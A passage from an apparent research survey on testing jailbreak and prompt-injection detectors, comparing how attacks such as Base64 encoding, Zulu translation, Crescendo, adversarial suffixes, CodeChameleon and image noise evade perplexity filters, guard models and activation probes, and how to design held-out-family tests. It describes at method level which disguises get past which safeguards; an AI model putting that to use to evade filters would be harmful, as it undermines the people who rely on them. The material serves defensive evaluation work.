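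Translation replaces every word but keeps the meaning. The attack works only if the target model understands the language. Zulu translations succeeded on 76% of questions with GPT-4, but on only 4% to 21% with five smaller open models. The perplexity filter cut their average success from 30% to 4%, while the original Llama Guard had no effect. Tehabsim and colleagues found that detection also varied with the target model. MTK, which uses the target's internal representations, detected 3% of Zulu prompts on Llama-2, 11% on Vicuna, 69% on Mistral and 75% on Llama-3.

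Encoding rewrites the request in a format such as Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Chu and colleagues' perplexity filter left Base64's average success rate unchanged at 16%, even though such a string looks easy for this kind of filter to catch. Llama Guard 3, a later version of the guard model, lowered the rate to 3%.

DrAttack splits a request into parts and replaces some of them with harmless-sounding synonyms, so no single part has to look harmful. The model then has to put the meaning back together. Crescendo works similarly across a conversation, starting with innocent questions and building on the model's answers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explains that detectors that read one turn at a time have difficulty with Crescendo because every turn looks harmless in isolation. A detector needs the earlier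 turns to identify the direction of the conversation.

When an attack hides a request by encoding it or splitting it into parts, the reply may be easier to classify than the input, because a model that decodes the message or reassembles the parts often answers in ordinary language.

### Attacks that use images

Liang and colleagues divide attacks on models that accept images into two kinds. In prompt manipulation, the attacker changes the text or image in ways a person could usually notice. In adversarial perturbation, the attacker uses gradients to calculate changes to the image.

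FC-Attack puts the words of the request in a flowchart, so a detector that reads only the written prompt does not receive them. JOOD transforms the input into an unfamiliar form, for example by blending images, so that the model is less likely to recognise harmful content. MML makes the model combine clues from the text and the image to recover the request. Its written prompt contains a conspicuous scrambled word list with instructions for using it.

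VAJM adds calculated noise to an image and leaves the written request unchanged. A text-only guard model can read the request as easily as before, but it can't detect the noise. UMK adds noise and also puts a machine-generated prefix before the text. These differences in the text a detector can read may help explain why the ranking of detectors changed so much between MML and UMK.

The target model's activations can retain signs of danger under all these disguises. In Liang and colleagues' tests, LoD's layer-by-layer estimates were on average lower for attacked inputs than for openly harmful requests, but higher than for harmless ones. But the ranges for attacked and harmless inputs overlapped at individual layers by 41% to 44% on average, depending on the model, so a simple threshold at each layer would not separate them reliably.

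### The same 850 requests with and without a suffix

An added suffix can make an input more suspicious to one detector and less suspicious to another. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with SAA, the attack that Chu and colleagues call LAA. The SAA prompts released with MTK all contained essentially the same request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so 500 such prompts amount to one test item. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a new set of 850 different requests, each combined with a released SAA template and suffix, and also scored the same requests without the suffix.

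These are MTK's results at a threshold intended to flag 5% of benign prompts from real users.

| Target model | Hit rate with suffix | Hit rate without suffix | AUROC with suffix | AUROC without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.2% | 93.5% | 0.940 | 0.979 |
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 96.9% | 0.851 | 0.986 |
| Mistral | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Vicuna | 1.8% | 6.7% | 0.745 | 0.781 |

On the two Llama models, the suffix made MTK miss requests that it otherwise caught. On Vicuna, MTK missed most of the requests even without the suffix, so the suffix cannot be the main reason for its failure there. A test that included only the attacked versions would have shown similarly low hit rates on Llama-3 and Vicuna and hidden this difference. (The gap between AUROC and hit rate on Llama-2 is a threshold effect.)

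MTK's scoring method offers a partial explanation. At each layer of the target model, MTK finds the k benign reference prompts nearest to the input and counts how many malicious ones are closer than each of them. If mⱼ is the count for the j-th nearest benign reference, the layer's value is

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ.

For example, r is 2 + 6/3 = 4 when k = 3 and the counts are 0, 2 and 4. If no malicious reference is closer than the benign ones, r is 2. MTK then checks whether the sequence of r values across layers is unusual for a benign prompt. SAA prompts had fewer malicious references nearby than benign prompts did on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, but more on Mistral.

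The strong result on Mistral also depends on the random seed, which selects the reference prompts, among other things. Across 50 seeds, MTK's median hit rate on the original SAA prompts was 30%, so the 99.9% in the table is not typical.

A windowed perplexity filter was much better than MTK at catching the original SAA prompts but much weaker on fluent attacks. At a threshold intended for 1% false alarms, it caught all the original SAA prompts on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, and 25% on Vicuna, while MTK caught less than 1% on every model. At the 5% setting, the filter caught an average of 25% across twelve attack families on Llama-2, compared with 57% for MTK.

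Chu and colleagues got a different result with their own perplexity filter. This attack succeeded 87% of the time with or without it. The template may explain the difference, because its ordinary text can dilute the suffix's high perplexity unless the filter scores the input in windows.

### The same 100 requests in three forms

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured what share of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests each of their detectors blocked in three forms: plain, with a fixed suffix, and with fluent framing sentences in front. A genetic search chose the framing sentences from a pool of 30 and left the request itself unchanged.

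| Detector | Vicuna: plain | Vicuna: suffix | Vicuna: fluent | Llama-2: plain | Llama-2: suffix | Llama-2: fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% | 94% | 93% | 49% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 0% |

The perplexity filter responded only to the improbable suffix. The middle-layer probe on Vicuna responded to the request, and both kinds of added text interfered with its response. The guard model could use either the suffix or the request, which may be why its results hardly changed. Its advantage was smaller when another language model reworded the requests themselves.

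The probe detected none of the fluent inputs, which is surprising because they still contained every word of the original request. It scored them 66.4 points lower on average than the plain requests, and their highest score was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. The framing had changed the model's internal representation of the request.

Part of that drop could come from the search itself, which looked for framings that the probe would not flag. But fluent framings usually got past the probe even when the search had not targeted it. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the detectors on prompts from searches aimed at other defences or at the undefended model, and the middle-layer probe blocked only 30 of those 700 prompts on Vicuna, or about 4%.

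On Llama-2, by contrast, the probe blocked 49% of the fluent inputs, but these were cases in which the search had found no prompt that evaded it. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on only one of those requests, so the block rate doesn't show that the probe would have prevented many harmful answers. The perplexity filter and the guard model had identical block rates on both targets because they read the prompt and not the target's activations.

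### Ten attacks and six filters on 417 requests

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined five public collections, removed requests with overlapping meanings, and kept 417 harmful requests in ten categories. Each has a benign counterpart on the same topic. They used ten attacks against seven target models and recorded what six filters detected.

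OpenAI's Moderation API and Llama Guard classify harmful content. Prompt Guard and InjecGuard look for attempts to override a model's instructions, and InjecGuard is also trained to reduce false alarms on ordinary text. The other two filters were GradSafe and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that Xin and colleagues used as a detector without further training.

The table gives the share of inputs each filter flagged before the target model replied. The attack results are for GPT-4-Turbo, except those for AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, which are for Qwen2.5-7B because the researchers did not run these two attacks on GPT-4-Turbo.

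| Input | Moderation API | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 77% | 96% | 100% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvPrompter (readable suffix) | 69% | 92% | 100% | 28% | 91% | 98% |
| Adaptive (template and suffix) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| AutoDAN (template) | 50% | 71% | 100% | 42% | 82% | 99% |
| DeepInception (nested story) | 73% | 88% | 100% | 85% | 15% | 99% |
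| PAIR (rewording) | 57% | 62% | 99% | 76% | 61% | 93% |
| TAP (rewording) | 61% | 69% | 100% | 24% | 79% | 97% |
| ReNeLLM (rewording and scenario) | 34% | 92% | 97% | 85% | 3% | 97% |
| DrAttack (splitting) | 57% | 62% | 100% | 34% | 10% | 98% |
| CodeChameleon (encoding in code) | 1% | 39% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Crescendo (several turns) | 76% | 96% | 100% | 45% | 97% | 96% |
| Matched benign requests | 5% | 6% | 100% | 6% | 12% | 14% |

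InjecGuard's 85% for DeepInception is probably a copying error. It matches InjecGuard's ReNeLLM figure, while the DeepInception figure is 54% for all four other target models. DeepInception uses a fixed template, so changing the target model should make little difference to an input filter. Some rows for the open models also appear to have figures in the wrong columns.

CodeChameleon shows most clearly what each filter detects. It encrypts the request and supplies a decryption function as part of a programming task. This removes the features that the content filters detect and adds features that InjecGuard detects. Under this attack, detection rates for the two content filters fell from 77% to 1% for the Moderation API and from 97% to zero for GradSafe, while InjecGuard's rate rose from 47% to 100%.

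The Moderation API also checked GPT-4-Turbo's responses to CodeChameleon and flagged 53% of them, close to the 54% of attempts that a GPT-4 judge considered successful. Llama Guard flagged 77% of the responses.

GradSafe also did badly on ReNeLLM, DrAttack and DeepInception. Xin and colleagues say its results are uneven because it relies on pairing a meaningful question with an answer that begins with "Sure". An indirect task, such as completing a story or a program, may not fit that pattern even though it contains a harmful request.

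Prompt Guard's near-perfect detection rate has no value here because it also flagged every benign request. Xin and colleagues still list Prompt Guard among the filters that can effectively block most attacks. But in Chu and colleagues' tests, many attacks got past it. The two groups may have used different thresholds or counted different labels as a detection, since Prompt Guard has separate labels for injected instructions and jailbreaks.

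No filter's results for Crescendo differ from its results for plain requests by more than three percentage points. The difference is so small that the text the filters scored probably still contained something close to the original request. If so, the results don't show how well a filter would detect an early turn that looks harmless.

If Prompt Guard is excluded, Xin and colleagues' conclusion that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack depends mostly on o3. It caught 93% to 100% of the attacked inputs in the table but also flagged 14% of the benign requests. These were difficult cases, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, so the rate on ordinary traffic could be lower. For each Crescendo sample, o3 took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds and GradSafe took 41 seconds.

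### Evading a filter and still getting a harmful answer

An attacker gains nothing from an input that gets past the filter but no longer produces a harmful answer. Xin and colleagues report that attacks which evade detection tend to be less effective against the model itself. On Mistral-7B without a filter, for example, the Adaptive attack succeeded on 99% of requests and ReNeLLM on 85%. The Moderation API's input check caught all of the Adaptive prompts, but 53% of the ReNeLLM attempts got past it and produced a harmful answer. DrAttack succeeded on only 67% of requests without a filter, yet 38% of its attempts got past the same check and succeeded.

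The loss of effectiveness was therefore worthwhile for an attacker facing the Moderation API. That changed with Llama Guard, against which 10% of ReNeLLM attempts and 15% of DrAttack attempts succeeded undetected. The best attack depends on the filter as well as the model, so the highest success rate without a filter is a poor guide to which attack is best.

Xin and colleagues also adapted TAP to a filter. TAP normally stops when a judge considers the answer harmful. In the adaptive version, the answer also had to pass the Moderation API. With that filter in place, standard TAP succeeded 28.4% of the time and adaptive TAP 88.3%, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter. The average number of iterations rose from 2.0 to 3.4. The filter did make more work for the attacker, as Xin and colleagues emphasise, but the adaptive attack recovered most of the lost success. Their more favourable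 results for filters apply to attacks that were not adapted to the filter.

### Why method names are a poor way to define families

The same attack is called SAA in Tehabsim and colleagues' study, LAA in Chu and colleagues' and Adaptive in Xin and colleagues'. Even after matching these names, readers combining results across studies will find that published taxonomies classify the same attack differently.

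| Attack | Class in Chu and colleagues | Class in Xin and colleagues | Change to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Feedback | Optimisation | Adds an unreadable suffix |
| PAIR | Feedback | Assisted by a language model | Rewords the request |
| AdvPrompter | Fine-tuning | Assisted by a language model | Adds a readable suffix |
| AutoDAN | Heuristic | Optimisation | Adds a readable template |
| SAA, LAA or Adaptive | Heuristic | Optimisation | Adds a template and a suffix |
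| DrAttack | Obfuscation | Obfuscation | Splits the request and changes words |

Chu and colleagues sort attacks first by whether they change the question, then by how they produce the new prompt, which gives six classes: human-written, obfuscation, heuristic, feedback, fine-tuning and generation-parameter attacks. Generation-parameter attacks change how the model samples its answer and leave the input alone, so an input detector receives only the plain question. The scheme is useful for studying what an attacker needs, such as access to gradients or a fine-tuned model. But a detector receives only the finished prompt, and very different methods can leave the same trace in it.

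In their own results, the same defence often worked on some attacks in a class but not others. Within the feedback class, the perplexity filter lowered GCG's success by 48 percentage points but had no effect on PAIR, TAP or COLD, a gradient method that produces more natural text. Within the obfuscation class, it worked on Zulu but not on Base64 or DrAttack. Prompt Guard reduced the success of template attacks to about zero in three classes. These attacks included MasterKey, which belongs to the fine-tuning class and starts from existing templates. AdvPrompter is in the same class but doesn't use such templates, and its success fell only from 34% to 29%.

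Grouping attacks by method can make a test look harder than it is. If a detector is trained on AutoDAN's templates and tested on human-written ones, the test templates belong to a new class in Chu and colleagues' taxonomy, but much of their wording could resemble the training data. Grouping attacks by what they change makes this overlap easier to notice.

Taxonomies that group attacks by their effect on the text also differ in which attacks they put together. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) puts translation, Base64, unusual alphabets and splitting words with punctuation into one "linguistic encoding" class. *JailBound* (2026) groups encodings with requests split across fragments or turns, because the harmful meaning appears only after reconstruction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* separates role-play and templates from wrappers and schemas, which put a request into a structured format.

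Each grouping can suit some detectors and not others. Translation and Base64 both hide English keywords, so a keyword filter may treat them alike, but Chu and colleagues' perplexity filter stopped one and not the other. In a detector test, a family should be narrow enough that its members leave similar signs in the input. Readable and unreadable suffixes therefore belong in separate families, even though both leave the request intact.

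Attacks that combine several changes are harder to classify. *JailBound* puts them in their own class, but that class could include both a translated role-play and an encoded request with a suffix, which have little in common. Researchers can avoid this by recording each change separately. SAA would then count as both a template and a suffix attack, and it would be only partly new to a detector trained on either kind of change.

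## Keeping attack families unseen

Whether an attack is new to a detector depends on the detector's training data. A role-play template is new to a guard model trained only on suffixes, but not to one trained on hundreds of similar templates. Attacks also differ in how new they are, although papers tend to call any new attack "unseen".

| What is new | Example | What could still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
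| The input | Another GCG suffix, after training on GCG suffixes | The typical output of that generator |
| The generator | ADC, which also searches for suffixes, after training on GCG | Signs that the whole family shares |
| The family | PAIR's rewordings, after training only on suffixes | The harmful request, if it is still legible |
| The source dataset | Prompts from another public collection | Any attack that both collections contain |
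| The period | Traffic from later months | Attacks that are still in circulation |

Tests usually get harder as they move from new inputs to new generators to new attack families. Tests on a new dataset or a later period don't fit on that scale. A new dataset usually has different requests and formatting as well as different attacks, and it may contain no new attacks. Later traffic mixes old and new attacks in unknown proportions.

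### Familiar and new test items

The detector may also have seen the test items in training. For example, the training data might contain "Who is the murderer in the novel?" with a suffix, labelled as an attack. If the detector later flags a role-play prompt in which a retired inspector discusses the case, it may have generalised from suffixes to role-play, or it may have learned that questions about this murderer are attacks. Only a test with a question that was absent from training can rule out the second explanation.

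| | Item appears in training | New item |
|---|---|---|
| Known family | Does the detector recognise the kind of input it was trained on? | Does detection carry over to new requests? |
| Unseen family | Does detection survive a new disguise on a familiar request? | Does detection survive when the request and the disguise are both new? |

An ordinary random split tests known attack families on new items only if the researcher splits by item. If the researcher splits the attacked inputs instead, one version of a request can land in the training data and another in the test data.

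A fixed-item test of unseen attack families should use only items that are new to the detector, and the same items for known and unseen families. Comparing familiar items with new ones takes more care, because they are different requests and may differ in difficulty. One solution is to split the items into two halves, train a separate detector on each half, and test both detectors on all the items. Each item is then familiar to one detector and new to the other.

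### Leave-one-family-out, step by step

The standard way to test a detector on an unseen attack family is to remove one known family from the training data and treat it as new.

1. Group the generators into families by what they change in an input. If an attack combines a template with a suffix, remove it from training whenever either family is held out.
2. Divide the items into training, validation and test items before generating any attacks, so that all versions of a request stay together.
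3. Choose a family to hold out, and remove its attacked inputs from the training and validation data.
4. Train the detector on the remaining families and on benign inputs. Use the validation data to choose its features and settings.
5. Set the threshold on benign validation inputs for the target false-alarm rate, then freeze it.
6. Apply the held-out family and the known families to the test items, and score all the results.
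7. Repeat the process for every other family.

The held-out family must not influence the choice of features or the threshold. A researcher can easily break this rule without training on the family, for example by trying several layers of a model and reporting the one that worked best on the held-out attacks.

The choice of layer and token position can matter a great deal. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. One held-out collection, LLMail, contains prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, in this case emails). The classifiers caught between 24% and 84% of its attacks, depending on the layer and token position. To compare models, Fomin selected the layer and position with the best average accuracy on held-out data, so the results of that comparison are probably somewhat optimistic.

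Each repetition also produces a different detector, because the training data changes. If the hit rate is 80% for held-out suffixes and 60% for held-out rewordings, rewordings may be inherently harder to detect, or the other families may have been poor training data for detecting them.

Training one more detector on all the families helps separate these explanations. Suppose this detector catches 92% of rewordings on the test items, and the detector trained without rewordings catches 61% of the same inputs. Most of the 31-point difference comes from not training on the family, although the smaller training set may contribute. If the two detectors instead catch 63% and 61%, rewording is hard for this type of detector to catch even after training on it.

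In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind. They applied 35 attacks to the same 300 harmful prompts and trained probes on each prompt's last-token activations. The probes predicted whether the attack would succeed, not whether the prompt contained an attack. When the training and test data included the same attacks, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two.

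Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and held out one at a time. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. Probes on the Mistral model did consistently better. The researchers conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt.

The test was easy in some ways. The researchers describe a random split and do not mention separating the data by request, so the probes had probably trained on many of the test requests combined with other attacks. The researchers also held out single attacks rather than whole families, so similar attacks from the same family could remain in the training data. The probes still transferred poorly, which suggests that the problem is real, although a probe that fails to predict whether an attack succeeds might still detect the attempt.

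### Training without any attacks

A stricter approach leaves all attacks out of the training data. *Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. In full-shot detection, every attack template in the test also appears in training. In few-shot detection, only some do. In zero-shot detection, the detector is trained only on benign prompts labelled 0 and plain harmful prompts labelled 1, then tested on benign prompts and jailbreaks made from harmful prompts. Liang and colleagues also trained their detector, LoD, without jailbreaks.

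Unlike leave-one-family-out, this design tests every attack on one detector that was trained on none of them, so researchers can compare hit rates across attacks with the same training data and threshold.

A zero-shot detector learns to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the test shows whether it still recognises harmful requests when each attack disguises them. The detector may do well without recognising any jailbreak technique. An operator with a library of known attacks would normally train a detector on them, so the zero-shot result doesn't predict how that detector would perform.

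Attacks can also influence a zero-shot detector through its design. The detector in *Alert* reads the fourth layer of the target model. Lin and colleagues chose that layer after measuring how much the activations for benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts differed at each depth, using AutoDAN for the jailbreaks. They then compared types of activation within the layer. For channel i, one number in the activation vector, and a prompt type p, they computed

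RD(i, p) = |mean of p − mean of harmful prompts| / standard deviation of harmful prompts.

A channel is useful if its value is large for benign prompts and small for jailbreaks, because jailbreaks then resemble the harmful prompts used in training. Lin and colleagues examined the 200 channels where the two values differed most. In two of the layer's intermediate signals, all the jailbreak values were below 1 and many of the benign values were above it. In the layer's ordinary hidden states, both sets were below 1, so they built their detector on the intermediate signals.

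This is a reasonable way to design a detector, but it requires jailbreak prompts. A later result on AutoDAN would not strictly count as a test on an unseen family, even though the training set contained no AutoDAN prompts. Across three attacks, the detector's average accuracy was at least 10% higher than the next best method's.

### Holding out a dataset

Holding out a whole dataset is often easier than sorting its attacks into families, because public datasets are already named and separated. Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 inputs, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and benign text. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the inputs together, then trains on four fifths and tests on the remaining fifth, in rotation. It gave an AUROC of 0.996 on Llama-3.1-8B. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and pooled the scores, the AUROC was 0.912. Across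 four models, the AUROC was 0.080 to 0.165 higher with cross-validation than with held-out datasets.

One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious inputs and five contain only benign ones, so for those eleven the source determines the label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. The problem also affects mixed datasets. On one that is half malicious and half benign, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included examples from that dataset and 69.1% when it did not.

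The gap measures more than the effect of unseen attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench both supply harmful requests without jailbreaks, yet Fomin's classifiers caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. With no attacks involved, the 48-point difference must come from the requests, the way they are presented (some HarmBench requests come with extra context) or the rest of the training data.

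Pooling may also contribute, because each held-out dataset has its own classifier and the pooled AUROC compares scores from all of them. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC can fall even if each separates harmful from benign inputs well. Fomin could not avoid pooling entirely, because a dataset that contains only attacks has no benign inputs to compare them with.

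### Holding out later months

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) split their data by date in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

That rise understates how hard new attacks are to detect if old ones keep circulating. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on the website JailbreakChat. The researchers simulated traffic by drawing ten jailbreaks a day, favouring templates that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, so popular templates could recur for months. Suppose 90% of later jailbreaks used familiar templates, and the detector still missed only 0.2% of those. An overall miss rate of 5.5% would then mean it missed about 53% of the jailbreaks that used new templates.

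The test items were new, however. Most of the templates had a blank space for a harmful request, and Piet and colleagues filled each one with a different request so that a detector could not succeed by memorising common phrases. They assigned the requests at random, which also makes it unlikely that one frequent template gets much harder requests than another. A template that appears only a few times could still get unusually hard or easy requests by chance. A fixed-item comparison would avoid this by giving every template the same requests.

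Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week on its own predictions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this raised the hit rate from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same rate as retraining on correct labels. But the training data then includes the previous week's attacks, so the result shows how well the detector adapts, not how well it handles an unseen family.

The researchers expected retraining to fail if a completely different technique appeared, so they built a separate monitor for that case. When a suspicious prompt draws a harmful reply, the monitor replaces the prompt's request with each of ten standard harmful requests and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the model's answers. This is in effect a small fixed-item test of the suspected jailbreak. The monitor caught some attacks that the retrained detector missed.

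### Hidden exposure to the test material

A researcher can remove a family by name and still leave copies of it in the training data. Piet and colleagues took their benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They examined 1,200 prompts whose answers a filter had flagged as toxic and found 54 jailbreaks. If these had stayed in the benign data, the detector would have learned to let such attacks pass. Other jailbreaks may have remained, because they checked only the flagged prompts.

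A researcher testing a detector that someone else trained has to find out what the training data contained. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors and found enough published information to check this for only two, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs.

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, a public test with malicious instructions hidden in emails, tables and code. It caught 95.1% of the attacks in the half of BIPIA reserved for testing, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Liu searched PIGuard's training data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation. The search found 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half and none from its test half. It also found 31% of BIPIA's clean emails.

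The test half would therefore pass a check for copied attacks, but PIGuard had trained on output from the same generator and on the same kinds of document. Its 95.1% hit rate measures performance on new inputs from a known generator. Adding the attacks from the training half raised the hit rate only to 97.9%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where the hidden instructions appear in the output of software tools, PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks.

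Having only the attack text in the training data helped much less. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but as short prompts rather than inside documents. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in a simulated shop's database. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. These results show no sign of a large benefit, though nine instructions are too few to rule out a modest one.

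Training data can resemble test data even when a search finds no shared attacks, as happened with Horizon-Labs, the other audited detector. Liu searched the five sources in its training data that contain planted instructions and found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. Horizon-Labs was still the best detector on both agent benchmarks, with hit rates of 82.2% and 100.0%. Liu attributes this to training on similar documents and tool outputs containing planted instructions.

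The searches find only exact copies, so they would miss a paraphrase or a new output from the same template. When the training data is secret, dates can sometimes rule out contamination. The training data for one of the language models that Liu used as a detector ends in December 2023, six months before the release of AgentDojo, so the model cannot have memorised that benchmark. Without a date or an audit, a suspicion of contamination, such as Young's about Qwen3Guard, has to be based on the scores.

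A fixed-item test needs two separate searches of the detector's training data, one for the requests and one for the attack templates or suffixes. If the requests turn up, the detector has already seen the test items. An attack family counts as seen if its templates or suffixes are in the training data, even if every finished prompt is new.

### How different the held-out family is

An attack held out of the training data can still closely resemble one that is in it. The eleven attack sources in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* include two rewording attacks, PAIR and TAP, and two suffix attacks, GCG and ADC. Holding out PAIR while training on TAP tests the detector on a new generator from a family it has already seen.

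Broad category labels don't settle the question either. Fomin compared holding out one dataset with holding out every dataset in its category.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |

Removing the whole category made a large difference only for plain harmful requests, where the two datasets have similar activations. For hidden instructions, the related datasets had apparently helped little, and accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points without them. The result for jailbreaks is harder to interpret. Besides the two datasets in that category, Fomin lists at least two mixed collections that include jailbreaks, and these seem to have stayed in the training data.

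Near-perfect results on held-out families are a reason to check whether the training data included closely related attacks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. They held out each of four attack families in turn from both training and validation. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks, with no false alarms.

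The four attacks produce their queries in different ways, such as paraphrasing, random mutation and a trained attacking model. But the classifier receives a graph of how similar each query is to earlier ones in the session, not the words themselves. Repeatedly rephrasing the same question creates a chain or cluster of similar queries, whatever method produced the wording. A family that uses a new method may therefore give the classifier almost the same features as the other families.

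The other results are consistent with this explanation. In the main tests, which mixed attacks into streams of ordinary queries, the detector caught between 91.14% and 100% of attacks. The held-out test, which used equal numbers of benign and attack graphs, was apparently easier. A more distant family would extract the instructions in one query or a series of dissimilar queries, and Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions and sparse attacks may escape detection. Four families are also a small sample to generalise from.

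*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* offers a way to measure distance. It treats each attack method on each target model as a source. For a new prompt, it measures how far the target model's activations are from the average for a known source k, taking the spread into account. It then compares that distance with the distances of n prompts set aside from the same source:

p_k = (1 + number of those prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1).

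If 4 of 99 prompts are at least as far away, p_k is 5/100, or 0.05. The evidence that the new prompt doesn't belong to source k is −log p_k, here about 3.0. To measure the separation of a whole new source, the method averages this evidence over the source's prompts, takes the lowest average among the known sources and subtracts the alarm threshold τ:

Δ = min_k [average of −log p_k] − τ.

The method takes the minimum across known sources because an attack that closely resembles even one of them is already familiar. With the study's threshold of 2.386, Δ is positive only if the geometric mean of the new source's p-values is below about 0.09 for every known source.

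The researchers held out each of the eleven attack methods in turn and set the threshold using only known sources. The correlation between Δ and how often their monitor detected the held-out source was 0.98. A high correlation is less surprising because the monitor raises an alarm when a running average of the same evidence stays above τ. The study was also partly exploratory, since the researchers had seen earlier results on unseen sources before they designed the main data split. A second split of the same data gave a similar correlation.

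Many of the held-out sources were hard to tell from known ones. When thresholds were set to keep false alarms rare, two versions of the monitor detected 46% and 65% of the switches to a new source in longer streams of prompts. Limited sensitivity may explain some of the misses, but the results also suggest that an attack with a new name is often not very new to the target model.

The monitor is meant to detect new sources, not harm, so these results don't show that jailbreak detectors miss distant attacks more often. To test that, a researcher could calculate Δ for each held-out family from the features the detector uses, then compare Δ with how much the hit rate on the same items drops when the family is left out of training.

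## Benign inputs and thresholds

Applying every attack to the same harmful requests makes the attacked inputs comparable, but a detector test also depends on benign inputs. They are usually used to set the threshold, which determines how many attacked inputs the detector catches. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 20% of benign inputs may be no better than one that catches 60% and flags 1%, because lowering the second detector's threshold would raise both of its rates. The shares of attacks caught are comparable only when the detectors have the same false-alarm rate on the same kind of benign input.

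### Setting the threshold

To hold false alarms at a target rate α, a researcher scores a calibration set C of benign inputs and uses a high quantile of the scores as the threshold:

t = Q_{1−α} { s(x) : x ∈ C }

Here s(x) is the detector's score for input x, and Q_{1−α} is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores.

Suppose C contains 200 benign prompts, and their eleven highest scores are 0.93, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74, 0.72, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.66. With α = 5%, ten prompts may score above the threshold, so t is 0.66 and an attacked input that scores 0.70 counts as a hit. With α = 1%, only two may score above it, so t is 0.84 and the same input counts as a miss.

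The false-alarm rate on new inputs matches the target only approximately, even when the inputs are from the same traffic. For a 5% target and 200 calibration prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues treat a measured rate of up to about 9% as possible by chance. Stricter targets need more calibration prompts. With a 1% target and 100 calibration prompts, only one prompt scores above the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 5.4%.

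Operators want strict limits on false alarms because most traffic is harmless. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, a detector that catches 90 of them at a 5% false-alarm rate also flags about 5,000 harmless prompts, so 98% of its alarms are false.

### Three kinds of benign input

Different benign inputs reveal different faults. These examples continue the case in which the model must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel.

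| Benign input | Example | What a false alarm suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | "How long do lentils take to cook?" | Typical users will run into the detector |
| Harmless request on the same topic | "Who wrote the novel?" | The detector responds to the topic or its vocabulary |
| Harmless request put through the attack | The retired inspector's scene, ending with "Who wrote the novel?" | The detector responds to the form of the attack |

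Detectors often flag harmless requests on sensitive topics more than ordinary traffic, but the gap varies. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 1.4% of ordinary instructions and 2.2% of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only 11 and 22 false alarms. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector for text with images that flagged 18.35% of 218 harmless queries containing harmful-sounding words, the lowest rate among the detectors compared.

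The harmless label is debatable for some requests. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tested a detector based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and found that harmful and benign prompts became harder to separate when JailbreakBench's benign requests replaced ordinary chat. One of those requests asks for an email that prompts a user for their login credentials. This is close to asking for a phishing email, so flagging it is arguably correct.

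The third kind of benign input is the least common in published tests. WildJailbreak, a public collection, has 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, alongside 2,000 harmful ones. A fast screening model in *CT0* (2026) caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, the rates were 95.5% and 16.2%. Since both groups use jailbreak styles, the model must have been responding to more than style.

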